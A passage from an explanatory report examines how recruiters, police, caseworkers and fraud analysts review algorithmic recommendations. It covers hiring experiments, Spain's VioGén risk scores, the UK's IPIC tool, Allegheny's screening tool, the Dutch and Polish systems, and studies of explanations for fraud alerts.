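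The Washington candidates were nearly equal in quality, and participants had four minutes to find differences between long résumés. The European applicants differed in age, education, income and interview score, all listed in a short table. Participants in the European study had just said which of these mattered to them and had seen a summary of their answers, so they could easily apply their own preferences instead of following the system's grade. They also knew how the system treated gender and nationality, whereas the Washington researchers concealed their study's purpose until the end.

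The most likely explanation is that recommendations have the most influence on people who have little other information. They would then influence a recruiter with 3 minutes for each application more than a hiring manager who has interviewed all the finalists. Neither experiment tested this directly, and nobody has given both tasks to the same people.

The European stakes were also small, even though participants were paid by results. An HR participant who always followed the generic system would have picked applicants who got about 5 more sums right than those the participants actually chose, a difference worth roughly 85 cents.

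Neither group was good at telling which recommendations deserved trust. The Washington participants accepted most of the advice and followed biased recommendations in whichever direction the bias ran. The European professionals ignored most of the advice, but they were as likely to follow a system that discriminated, and that they knew might discriminate, as one that didn't.

### Recruiters filling real vacancies

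The most encouraging field evidence comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, whose recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 vacancies over 27 months and compares how often qualified men and qualified women appeared on the software's lists, on lists recruiters built alone, and on lists from recruiters who checked the recommendations and then searched for more people.

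The recruiters' own lists were more balanced by gender than the software's, and the combined lists were the most balanced of all. The recruiters probably didn't balance their lists on purpose, because the system hides names, photos and gender. A more likely reason is that they looked further. They viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23 people, using the recommendations as a starting point that they could add to. The invented employer's recruiter, by contrast, has time only for the top of the software's list.

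However, recruiters chose when to check the recommendations, often according to how difficult the vacancy seemed or which industry it was in. A balanced list may have been easier to produce for those vacancies anyway. Jobindex also doesn't know who was hired, and Kaya works there. So this is good evidence that people and software can produce fairer lists together, but it doesn't prove that the human review caused the improvement.

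In an earlier field experiment, by contrast, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci found that AI scores corrected a human bias. Evaluators who didn't see the scores rated female applicants lower than male ones, and showing evaluators the scores closed the gap. Evaluators who ignored the scores would have kept the bias.

Two other trials gave recruiters more information about candidates. In *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen by recruiters who saw reports from AI-run interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen by résumé screening. The final interviewers didn't know which method had selected each person. The paper leaves open whether the gain would extend to senior or non-technical jobs.

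The larger trial, at a recruitment firm hiring entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines, covered 70,884 applications for 48 job postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test. Applicants in the AI interview group were 12% more likely to get an offer, although professional recruiters had forecast otherwise. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 18% more likely to stay at least a month, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment.

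These trials, which are sometimes cited as evidence that people and AI decide well together, show that recruiters can make good use of AI-run interviews. But an interview gives the recruiter something to assess, such as how the candidate explained a problem, which a bare rank doesn't. In the Philippine trial the AI didn't rank anyone. *Better Together* compared a résumé with an interview report, so much of the gain may have come from having interviewed people at all. Neither result shows whether a recruiter would notice that a ranking was biased.

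### When overriding makes the hire worse

Human review can also make results worse, because people sometimes override good suggestions. According to Gaudeul and colleagues, bankers advised by the generic system chose applicants who repaid about 110 points on a loan of 100, while the applicants it recommended repaid about 120. With the fair system, the figures were 107 and 115. Bankers without advice got 109, about what they would have got at random, so the advice didn't improve their results. The researchers trained the systems on the same applicants that the professionals judged, so the software's lead is probably exaggerated.

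Recruiters judging real job applicants may also do worse than software. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score the same 1,019 interviews for technology jobs in the United States. A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found work and how senior the job was. On shortlists based on the AI's scores, the share of women was also over 10 percentage points higher, and the share of people from under-represented racial groups was over 7 points higher.

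The researchers identified some reasons for the recruiters' poorer predictions. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and the first answer influenced how they marked the later ones. They also bunched their marks together, which made candidates harder to tell apart. An employer could reduce some of these problems without AI, for example by having recruiters mark all the answers to one question before moving to the next.

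A recruiter who routinely overrides a tool like this will probably make worse choices, and may make less diverse ones, which is a reason not to treat overrides as proof of a conscientious review. But success on LinkedIn isn't the same as performance in the job advertised, and the recruiters never saw the AI's scores, so nobody knows whether they would have used them well. The tool also relied on answers that applicants recorded without an interviewer. Asking for these recordings cut the share who continued with the application by about 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. Many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out, so the tool could not recommend them, and women were less likely than men to finish.

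A better tool can also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when the AI was better. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If this happens in practice, an employer that upgrades its software may get better rankings but weaker review, and the remaining errors will be harder to catch.

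An accurate system can also be discriminatory. In the Joint Research Centre experiment, applicants recommended by the generic system, which used gender and nationality, got about 65 sums right on average, compared with 61 for those recommended by the fair system and 60 for the people participants actually chose. The generic system's advice was therefore the most profitable. Even if its true advantage was smaller, a recruiter told to follow the most accurate tool would have followed the discriminatory one. An employer can't justify rejecting women on the grounds that gender improved a model's predictions.

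### Human review as protection against a biased ranking

Review improves on the software only if people override more wrong suggestions than right ones. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no suggestions and 80 are right. One recruiter overrides 10 but can't tell good suggestions from bad, so she reverses about 8 right ones and 2 wrong ones. That leaves about 74 right decisions, fewer than the software alone. A second recruiter also overrides 10, but 8 of those suggestions are wrong, so the total rises to 86. Both recruiters agree with the tool 90% of the time. A third overrides 45 at random and gets about 53 right.

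The European professionals were most like the third recruiter. By ignoring the software so often, they reduced the effect of the generic system's bias, but they also lost most of the benefit of good advice, and their own preferences still influenced their choices. A biased ranking would have less effect on people like this, but that is hardly a safeguard. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

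However, Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) in which people relied less on hiring recommendations when they noticed that these were biased. Such bias is hard to notice because it is a pattern across many decisions. Every candidate the software recommended in the Washington experiment was qualified, so checking a recommendation against the résumé would have revealed nothing wrong. Each participant also saw only one round of severe bias. Similarly, a recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time could check every application carefully without discovering that the tool usually puts white candidates first.

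The employer can look for the pattern because it holds the results for hundreds or thousands of applicants. It needs to compare the software's recommendations with the final decisions, since a fair ranking can still lead to biased choices, as it did for Italians assessed by German professionals. A single overall figure may not be enough. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes an audit by Galdón-Clavell (2026) of a partly automated public employment service, covering about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. The overall results looked balanced, but there were disparities at some salary levels, in some age groups and among people in more than one disadvantaged group. The auditor couldn't tell whether the software or the staff had caused these disparities, because the data couldn't separate their effects.

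## What caseworkers and police do with risk scores

Police officers and caseworkers often know more about a case than a recruiter knows about an applicant. Many have interviewed the person or can look up years of records, so they have a better chance of noticing that a suggestion is wrong. Evidence from five public systems shows that they sometimes act on what they know, but in two of the five, staff kept almost every result the software gave them.

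### How VioGén turns answers into protection

When a woman in Spain reports a violent partner or ex-partner, the police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that he will attack her again. It has run since 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own systems. An officer interviews the woman, may check police databases and speak to witnesses, and then marks whether each of 35 risk indicators is present. The indicators include weapons, escalating threats, extreme jealousy and whether the woman has said she wants to leave.

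Each indicator has a weight, and the software adds up the weights of those the officer marked. The total determines whether the risk level is negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, gives the thresholds for an earlier version of the questionnaire. A total of up to 9.4 points meant negligible risk, up to 21.9 low, up to 34.7 medium and up to 45.3 high. Any higher total meant extreme risk.

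A woman with 10 points and a woman with 21 would both have been rated low risk, but one more indicator might have moved the second to medium. Police reassess extreme-risk cases within 72 hours, high-risk cases within 7 days, medium-risk cases every 30 days and low-risk cases every 60 days. Since 2019 the software has also run a second calculation for the risk of homicide, which can raise the risk level automatically.

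The designers set the thresholds so that few dangerous cases would be rated at the bottom level and most of the serious ones would be rated medium or above. They also wanted the number of cases at each level to match the resources available for protection. "Low risk" therefore partly means that the police expect other cases to be more urgent.

The level determines which protection measures the woman receives. At the lowest levels, officers check on her discreetly from time to time, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). At the highest, they may give her an alarm button, track the man's movements or guard her home. The officer also sends the level to the prosecutors and judges who will handle her case.

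Officers can raise the level if they think the woman is in more danger than the software has calculated, but they can't lower it, even if they think it is too high. This prevents one dangerous kind of override, in which an officer downplays the risk.

### Where the 95% figure comes from

Reports on VioGén usually mention that officers keep the software's risk level in about 95% of cases. Eticas attributes the figure to a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, and AlgorithmWatch also dates it to 2014. Spanish officials gave the same figure to The New York Times for an investigation that The Star republished in 2024, but the article doesn't specify which years the figure covers. The 2014 study is the only identifiable source, and it predates at least one major revision of the questionnaire.

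Eticas also gives the figure as 95% of officers choosing not to alter the score, which would be a different finding. If officers keep the level in 95% of cases, all of them might raise it occasionally, or a few might raise it often while the rest never do.

A high agreement rate alone proves little, and these officers cannot lower the risk level. But about 87% of active cases in 2021 were at the two lowest levels, so officers had plenty of room to raise the level.

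Raising a woman's risk level creates more work for the police. In 2021 there were about 29,000 active low-risk cases. If officers had moved one in ten of them to medium, routine reassessments for those 2,900 women would have risen from about 1,450 a month to 2,900, not counting any extra patrols. A police union told The New York Times that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer with that many cases may hesitate to raise a low rating even when they doubt it.

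### What happened to women at the lower levels

Spain's Interior Ministry, which runs VioGén, reports that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk have reported further harm. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. The ministry would not disclose their risk levels, so The New York Times used judicial reports that gave the levels of 98 women later killed by partners or ex-partners. Of these, 55 had been rated at negligible or low risk.

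Despite those 55 deaths, the risk levels do seem to have some predictive value. The two lowest levels held about 83% of active cases when the newspaper reported, but only 56% of the 98 deaths. On those figures, a woman at medium risk or above was roughly four times as likely to be killed as a woman at a lower level. The comparison is rough because the deaths and the caseload come from different years. Police protection may also have prevented some deaths at the higher levels, which would make the software look less accurate than it is.

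According to a leaked judicial document cited by AlgorithmWatch, 14 of 15 women who were killed in 2014 after reporting their abuser had a low or "non-specific" rating. In 2015, the earliest year in Eticas' figures, 94% of active cases were at the two lowest levels. So 14 out of 15 is about what one would expect if the rating had nothing to do with who died, although 15 deaths are too few to be sure.

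The ministry objects to judging VioGén by homicides because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and in others the killer was a different partner. It also says homicide is too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women who had reported violence were later killed. These are fair objections to using the 55 deaths as an error rate, but they don't explain why the officers handling those cases left them at the two lowest levels. Officers can only raise a level, so each had either accepted the software's result or raised it from negligible to low.

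Officers may have little information with which to check a risk score, as the case of Lobna Hemid shows. Her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack in January 2022. VioGén rated her at low risk, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbours who had heard her screams said the police never interviewed them. According to a police report, Hemid was tired and wanted to end the questioning and go home. An officer checking the risk level would have relied largely on the same incomplete interview that produced it.

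A low rating can also influence judges, who were not at the interview. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible VioGén rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a court case against the state for failing to assess her risk properly. But María del Carmen Gutiérrez, a judge in Málaga, told the BBC that she sometimes grants orders to women rated at negligible or low risk (*Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*).

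### The dispute over the Eticas audit

Eticas offered to audit VioGén from the inside, confidentially and free of charge, but the ministry never accepted the offer. Eticas instead used public records of homicides and interviews with 31 women who had gone through the system. More than 80% of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had answered it while in shock, and one had a panic attack and went to hospital. About 35% said nobody had told them their risk level.

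Juan José López-Ossorio, who heads the ministry's research on gender violence and helped to create VioGén, dismisses the audit because Eticas did not have the system's data. He also worries that an outside audit could endanger the women whose cases are in the system. He is right that the lack of data limits what the audit can show about accuracy. Public records of deaths can't show how often VioGén is wrong across hundreds of thousands of cases, and Eticas found its interviewees through a survivors' network, so the 80% may not apply to women in general. But the ministry had the data and chose not to share it. The interviews are also good evidence of the state some women are in when they answer, which the ministry's data would not necessarily reveal.

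### Whether VioGén reduces officers' own bias

VioGén's supporters argue that the alternative is an officer's unaided opinion. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who has advised the programme since its early years, says investigations used to depend on each officer's experience. If an inexperienced officer interviews a woman late at night, a standard set of questions may reveal a danger the officer would not have asked about.

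This is a serious argument, and the experiences of two women Eticas interviewed show the problem it addresses. The first was a migrant whose local police refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. She travelled to another city, where officers took the complaint and VioGén rated her at high risk. The second waited at a police station until the shift changed because the first officer had called her a liar. Once someone used the questionnaire properly, its result may well have been fairer than the judgement of the officers who had turned the women away.

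The software can't correct the bias of an officer who refuses to open a case. It also depends on officers to decide whether each indicator counts as "present". A sceptical officer could leave three indicators unmarked, receive a low rating and accept it. The records would show that the officer agreed with the software, even though the rating came largely from the officer's own judgement.

The Spanish government credits the VioGén software with reducing repeat attacks from 40% of cases to 15%. Nobody can say how much of the fall is due to the software, because Spain changed much else about its response to violence against women in those years, and withholding protection from a comparison group would be unacceptable. Juanjo Medina, a criminologist who has studied VioGén, told the BBC that researchers still don't have good answers about how police use it.

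### The changes since January 2025

In January 2025 the government announced VioGén 2. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the new version removes the "no risk" label, another translation of "negligible", and requires police to enter more information about each woman. It also makes it easier for agencies to share information and gives some women personal protection plans. After a killing in February 2025, the BBC reported that the negligible category would "soon" disappear, so the change evidently took some time to reach police stations.

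Removing the "negligible" label should stop officers and judges from taking a low score as a guarantee that a woman is safe. More information should improve the calculation if officers have time to collect it. But in November 2024, before the change, about 85% of more than 100,000 active cases were at the bottom two levels, and a woman who moves from "negligible" to "low" may receive little extra protection. The 95% figure also predates the change, so it doesn't show whether officers now raise the level more often.

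### IPIC: one click to accept, an explanation to reject

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which case an immigration official should work on next and what action to consider. It applies "business rules", which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions, and lists the results in order of priority. The official accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

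Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes training material that the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. Officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation, but not a decision to accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, though the group doesn't say how long in either case.

Privacy International argues that this unequal effort, combined with targets and backlogs, encourages officials to approve recommendations without examining them. The stronger part of its argument is that officials must explain rejections but not acceptances. If each explanation takes 2 minutes, an official who rejects 30 recommendations in a day spends an hour writing explanations that a colleague who accepts all 30 doesn't have to write. The time limits are harder to interpret. They give officials more opportunity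 to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse, but the Home Office might have a practical reason to close an acceptance sooner if staff are about to act on it.

The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) records the Home Office's position in a dispute over the documents. The Home Office says IPIC only makes recommendations, does no profiling and sets no targets for acceptance or rejection. It says staff are "encouraged to reject" a recommendation when they think the action is wrong. Accepting a recommendation doesn't carry out the action, because someone must still enter it in the main casework system. According to the Home Office, IPIC helps officials choose cases and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail.

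Privacy International reads the training material differently, saying it mentions recommendations on bail conditions, deportations and cases under the EU Settlement Scheme, which covers EU citizens who lived in the UK before Brexit. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the documents. It did not examine whether officials assess recommendations properly in practice.

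The extra step in the casework system is a useful safeguard only if someone reconsiders the case at that point. An official can copy an accepted recommendation from one screen to another without assessing the case. The records can also be wrong. Privacy International says that the Home Office has listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. An official can catch such an error only by checking the recommendation against another source.

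On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses in reviews of electronic monitoring. Computer Weekly puts the submission at 94 pages. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, published by Privacy International, says the submission argues, among other claims, that human review is so inadequate that some decisions may be solely automated. As of 30 May 2026 the group's page on the complaint gave no outcome. The dispute has not revealed how often officials accept IPIC's recommendations, so the documents show what the design encourages, but nobody outside the Home Office knows how officials respond to it.

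### Allegheny County: when the score was wrong

The best evidence that reviewers can resist a wrong score comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20 that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from public records about the family. The county investigates reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves a different decision.

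For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores screeners had seen. They could therefore identify wrong suggestions that reviewers had handled in their normal work, which is rarely possible in studies of real decisions.

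The screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. If the screen showed 8 for a family that should have scored 16, a screener who relied on the score alone would treat the family like any other with an 8. The actual screeners' decisions were closer to what the correct scores would have suggested.

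They could do this because they had heard or read the caller's allegations, which the tool did not use, and could look up the family's history in the county's records. If the fault caused the software to miss earlier reports about a child, the screener might still find them. A screener could reach a better decision without suspecting a fault, by assessing the family from the call and the records and giving that assessment some weight.

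The study can't separate the effect of the call from the effect of the records, and it doesn't show that screeners caught every wrong score. The screeners had also practised making these decisions without a score, which staff who join later won't have done.

However, later research supports the explanation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) studied four years of the county's decisions and found that the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated was 9%, compared with 20% if the algorithm alone had decided. Workers said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limits. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) also found that workers drew on details the tool didn't have, although pressure from the organisation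 affected how much they relied on the tool.

### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk. Staff manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but had little information to help them do so. The model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

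Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the reviewer received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. A reviewer in that position has no particular claim to check, such as an income that doesn't match a tax return, and has to search the whole file for a problem. If an applicant's nationality had raised the score, the reviewer could not have known to discount it.

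A reviewer who searches a file for problems also tends to find some. A parent might have lost a receipt or failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs. Under its strict reading of the law at the time, the tax authority could demand repayment of the full year's benefit for an error like that. The reviewer might then conclude that the model had been right to select the family, even though a similar search would have found similar errors in many low-scoring files.

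The model was only one part of the scandal that brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. People set the strict repayment rules and chose to investigate whole groups of parents for fraud, and those decisions did much of the damage. Amnesty's account is strong evidence of what reviewers lacked, but it doesn't measure how often they would have cleared an application if they had known the reasons for its risk score.

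### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles in 2014. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the software gave points for the answers and for details such as age and education. The profile determined what help the person could get. People in the third profile, whom the system treated as furthest from finding work, were eligible for very little.

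Clerks had the authority to change the profile, but according to official figures they did so in 0.58% of cases. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group that studied the system, gave three reasons: clerks lacked the time to consider the result in detail, feared trouble with their supervisors if they changed it, and believed the process was objective.

Unlike the Dutch reviewers, these clerks had just spoken to the person and knew which answers had led to the result, so a lack of information can't fully explain why they rarely overrode it. The 0.58% may also understate their influence because, as with VioGén, the person who reviewed the result had also entered the answers. A clerk who expected an answer to put someone in the wrong profile could have recorded it more favourably to get the profile they wanted without an override.

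Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the system's legal basis in 2018 because a regulation rather than a statute set out what data to collect. The government abolished profiling the following year. The ruling concerned who may make such rules, so it did not address whether the clerks' review had been adequate.

### Why some reviewers departed from the software

The five systems differ in what reviewers knew, how much time they had, what they were allowed to change and what disagreement cost them.

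| System | Information | Time | Authority | Cost of disagreeing | What reviewers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén | Interview, police records, sometimes witnesses | Often short, according to police unions | May raise the level, not lower it | More protection work for the police | Kept about 95% of levels, in a figure from 2014 |
| IPIC | Case records, some with errors | Backlogs, according to Privacy International | May accept or reject | A written explanation | Unknown |
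| Allegheny | The allegations and the family's records | Enough to look up records | May depart from the score | A supervisor's approval at the highest scores | Followed wrong scores less often |
| Dutch benefits | The file, but no reason for selection | Unknown | Decided after a manual review | Unknown | Unknown |
| Polish profiles | The clerk's own interview | Short, according to clerks | May change the profile | Possible trouble with supervisors | Changed 0.58% of profiles |

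The evidence is strongest for information as a cause. If the Allegheny screeners had known only the score, they could have departed from it at random, but they could not have treated wrong scores differently from correct ones. They must have learned about the family's real situation from another source. That source needs to be independent of whatever made the score wrong. A Spanish officer may have a long interview to consult, but if the woman was too frightened to mention the death threats, the interview and the risk level will be wrong in the same way.

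Polish clerks had the information but rarely used it to change a profile. Lack of time is a plausible reason, since the clerks mentioned it themselves. Eticas also cites research suggesting that Spanish officers relied on VioGén more when their workload rose during the Covid-19 pandemic. But people's explanations of their own behaviour can be unreliable, as the European recruitment experiment showed, and the pandemic changed more than workload. None of these studies compared reviewers who were given different amounts of time.

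Reviewers can correct a result only if they have the authority to change it. The clearest example is VioGén, whose rules prevent officers from lowering a risk level, whatever they know. But Polish clerks could change any profile and seldom did, so giving reviewers this authority doesn't mean they will use it.

Caseworkers may accept a system's suggestions because disagreeing is difficult or risky for them. That would fit the pattern in Poland and could matter a great deal in IPIC, but the evidence for it is thin. Allegheny is a partial counterexample, because screeners there departed from wrong scores even when they needed a supervisor's approval, though they might have done so more often without that requirement. Needing approval to investigate fewer families is also different from fearing that a supervisor will hold the request against you, which is closer to what the Polish clerks described.

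## What analysts do with flagged transactions

Software flags a transaction, and a fraud or money-laundering analyst decides whether there is an innocent explanation. Analysts usually work from records, without first interviewing the customer as a police officer or job centre clerk would. A bank often learns later whether a payment was fraudulent, because the owner of a stolen card disputes the charge. It may never learn whether a transaction was money laundering, so it has to look for its analysts' mistakes deliberately.

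### Blocking a payment and reporting a suspicion

A payment fraud analyst releases or blocks a purchase, often within about a minute. An anti-money-laundering (AML) investigator usually reviews transactions that have already gone through. According to *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), an AML analyst decides whether an alert has a benign explanation, needs deeper investigation or should be reported to the authorities as suspicious.

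In the United States, banks report suspicious transactions by filing a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, a bank must report transactions of at least $5,000 that it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" are suspicious, generally within 30 days of first detecting the relevant facts. A transaction qualifies without proof of a crime if it has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation for it after examining the available facts.

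Suppose a café that normally deposits $2,000 a week starts depositing $9,000. An investigator who finds that it has opened a second branch can close the alert. If the investigator instead assumes that business is good, they haven't examined the facts, but the alert is marked "closed" either way. If the café owner is laundering money, they won't report the mistake.

### Why most alerts are false

The *base rate* is the share of all transactions that really are suspicious. When it is very low, even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts.

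Suppose the invented bank also monitors its 100,000 daily payments for money laundering, and 100 of them are truly suspicious. Its software flags 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 payments. Analysts therefore receive 1,089 alerts and should close all but 90 (about 8%) of them. An analyst who closed every alert without opening it would be right 92% of the time but would miss all 90 suspicious payments.

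Real figures can be similar. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) cites a 2023 industry estimate that 90% to 95% of alerts are false. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports better results from a system for finding money mules (people whose accounts criminals use to move money). During a month of use with three full-time analysts, more than 89% of alerts proved worthwhile, up from 61% under the old rules. If the invented bank cut its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%, it would have about 100 false alerts a day instead of 999, and nearly half of its alerts would be real. Better software can therefore make analysts' work more rewarding, as long as it doesn't reduce false alerts by ignoring difficult cases.

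A heavy workload makes a low base rate harder to cope with. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes per alert and 6 productive hours a day. On those assumptions, the invented bank would need about 60 analysts, each reviewing 18 alerts a day and finding one or two worth reporting. In one FinCEN case against a Texas bank, analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day, according to Compliance Services Group, a consultancy. Over an eight-hour day, that leaves less than 5 minutes per alert.

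Such an analyst might easily stop looking closely, because almost every alert turns out to be innocent, nobody notices a wrongly closed one, and a careful investigation takes time from the rest of the queue. This would be the reverse of the automation bias described earlier, since the analyst would be dismissing the software's suggestions without checking them. The agreement rate would be very low instead of high, but careful work would produce a very low rate too.

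*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) cites industry figures suggesting that false alerts take up about 27% of financial crime teams' hours. That share is low if nine in ten alerts are false, even allowing for the teams' other work, so analysts probably close many false alerts quickly. Closing an alert quickly can be sensible if the explanation is obvious, but these figures don't show how often that is the case.

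### Testing fraud scores on real analysts

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, tested whether explaining a model's scores helps analysts focus on the right information. They studied an online merchant whose model scored purchases from 0 to 1,000. The merchant's system automatically approved purchases scoring under 500, 82.1% of the total, and rejected the 3.2% scoring above 617. Analysts reviewed the purchases in between, and about 15% of those were fraudulent.

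Three professional fraud analysts, the only ones available for this work, judged 500 past purchases in each of seven conditions. They could approve a purchase, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. First they saw only the purchase details and customer history, then the same kind of information with the model's score. The next three conditions added an explanation from a common method, either TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME. Each explanation listed the six details that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The last two conditions used fake explanations as placebos, which listed either random details or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. If analysts did better with these too, the content of the real explanations could not explain the improvement.

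The researchers measured *percent dollar regret*, the money lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. They counted a missed fraud on a $100 purchase as a $300 loss, because the merchant loses the goods, pays charges and may attract more fraud. They counted blocking a genuine $100 purchase as an $80 loss, based on a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth $300. They assumed that escalating a purchase always led to the right decision but added 10 minutes to the decision time.

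| What analysts saw | Money lost | Average time | Accuracy | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| With LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% |
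| With random explanation | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% |

With the score, analysts were faster and more accurate, but they still missed about half the fraud. They were more accurate because they blocked fewer genuine purchases. Blocking a genuine purchase cost the merchant much less than missing a fraudulent one, so the money lost hardly changed. Analysts were faster largely because they escalated fewer purchases, 2.2% with the score compared with 5.9% without it. At 10 minutes per escalation, that accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase.

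Adding explanations did not measurably reduce money lost or improve accuracy, and two of the three methods made analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones, but analysts felt more certain with the real ones. They said they were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24% when they saw only the score.

Accuracy is a particularly poor measure here. Approving every purchase without review would have been 85% accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. But by the researchers' cost figures, it would have lost about 13% of the possible revenue, assuming that fraudulent and genuine purchases were worth about the same. The analysts' reviews were worth having despite their lower accuracy.

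The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so even the 10-point drop in fraud caught when analysts saw explanations could be due to chance. Analysts also went through the conditions in sequence and received no feedback, which they said they would normally get. The study is a good reason not to pay for explanations on the assumption that they improve decisions, but a different kind of explanation might still help.

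### Why an earlier study favoured explanations

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, had already tested the same three methods with the same analysts and merchant. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the purchase details alone, 51% with the score added, and 57% to 60% with both a score and an explanation. Explanations seemed to restore most of the accuracy lost when the score was added. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this improvement as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not.

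The earlier researchers had selected purchases so that half were fraudulent, and judged success by accuracy. This gave missed frauds far more weight than they would have had in the merchant's real queue, and ignored how much each error cost. If the analysts had made mistakes at the same rates on purchases of which 15% were fraudulent, they would have been about 77% accurate with the details alone, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Accuracy with explanations would then have been slightly higher than with the details alone, instead of lower, even though the analysts were no better at spotting fraud.

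But the score alone would still have come last, so the mix of purchases doesn't explain the whole difference between the studies. The analysts may have behaved differently when half the purchases were fraudulent, because they were used to seeing far fewer. The earlier study also tested the score on only 200 purchases, so its poor result may partly be chance. It offered no option to escalate and included no fake explanations for comparison. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all these things at once, which makes their experiment more realistic, but it can't show which change mattered most.

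The two studies also provide a rough check on whether analysts become careless when fraud is less common. Analysts who saw only purchase details caught 36% of fraud when half the purchases were fraudulent and 49% when 15% were, the opposite of what one would expect. The comparison favours the later study because it counted escalations as correct. Also, 15% is still nearly twice the invented bank's rate of real AML alerts, so the result is weak evidence of how an investigator would perform after a year of closing false alerts.

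More recent studies have tested explanations and reports written by language models, but they rely heavily on analysts' opinions. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated drafts of suspicious activity reports at 70% for completeness and estimated time savings of 61%. The money mule analysts also said that written explanations made alerts easier to assess. Neither result establishes that analysts made better decisions, and the merchant's analysts became more confident without losing less money. The share of worthwhile mule alerts did rise, but the bank had replaced the detection system as well as adding explanations, so the explanations may not have caused the rise.

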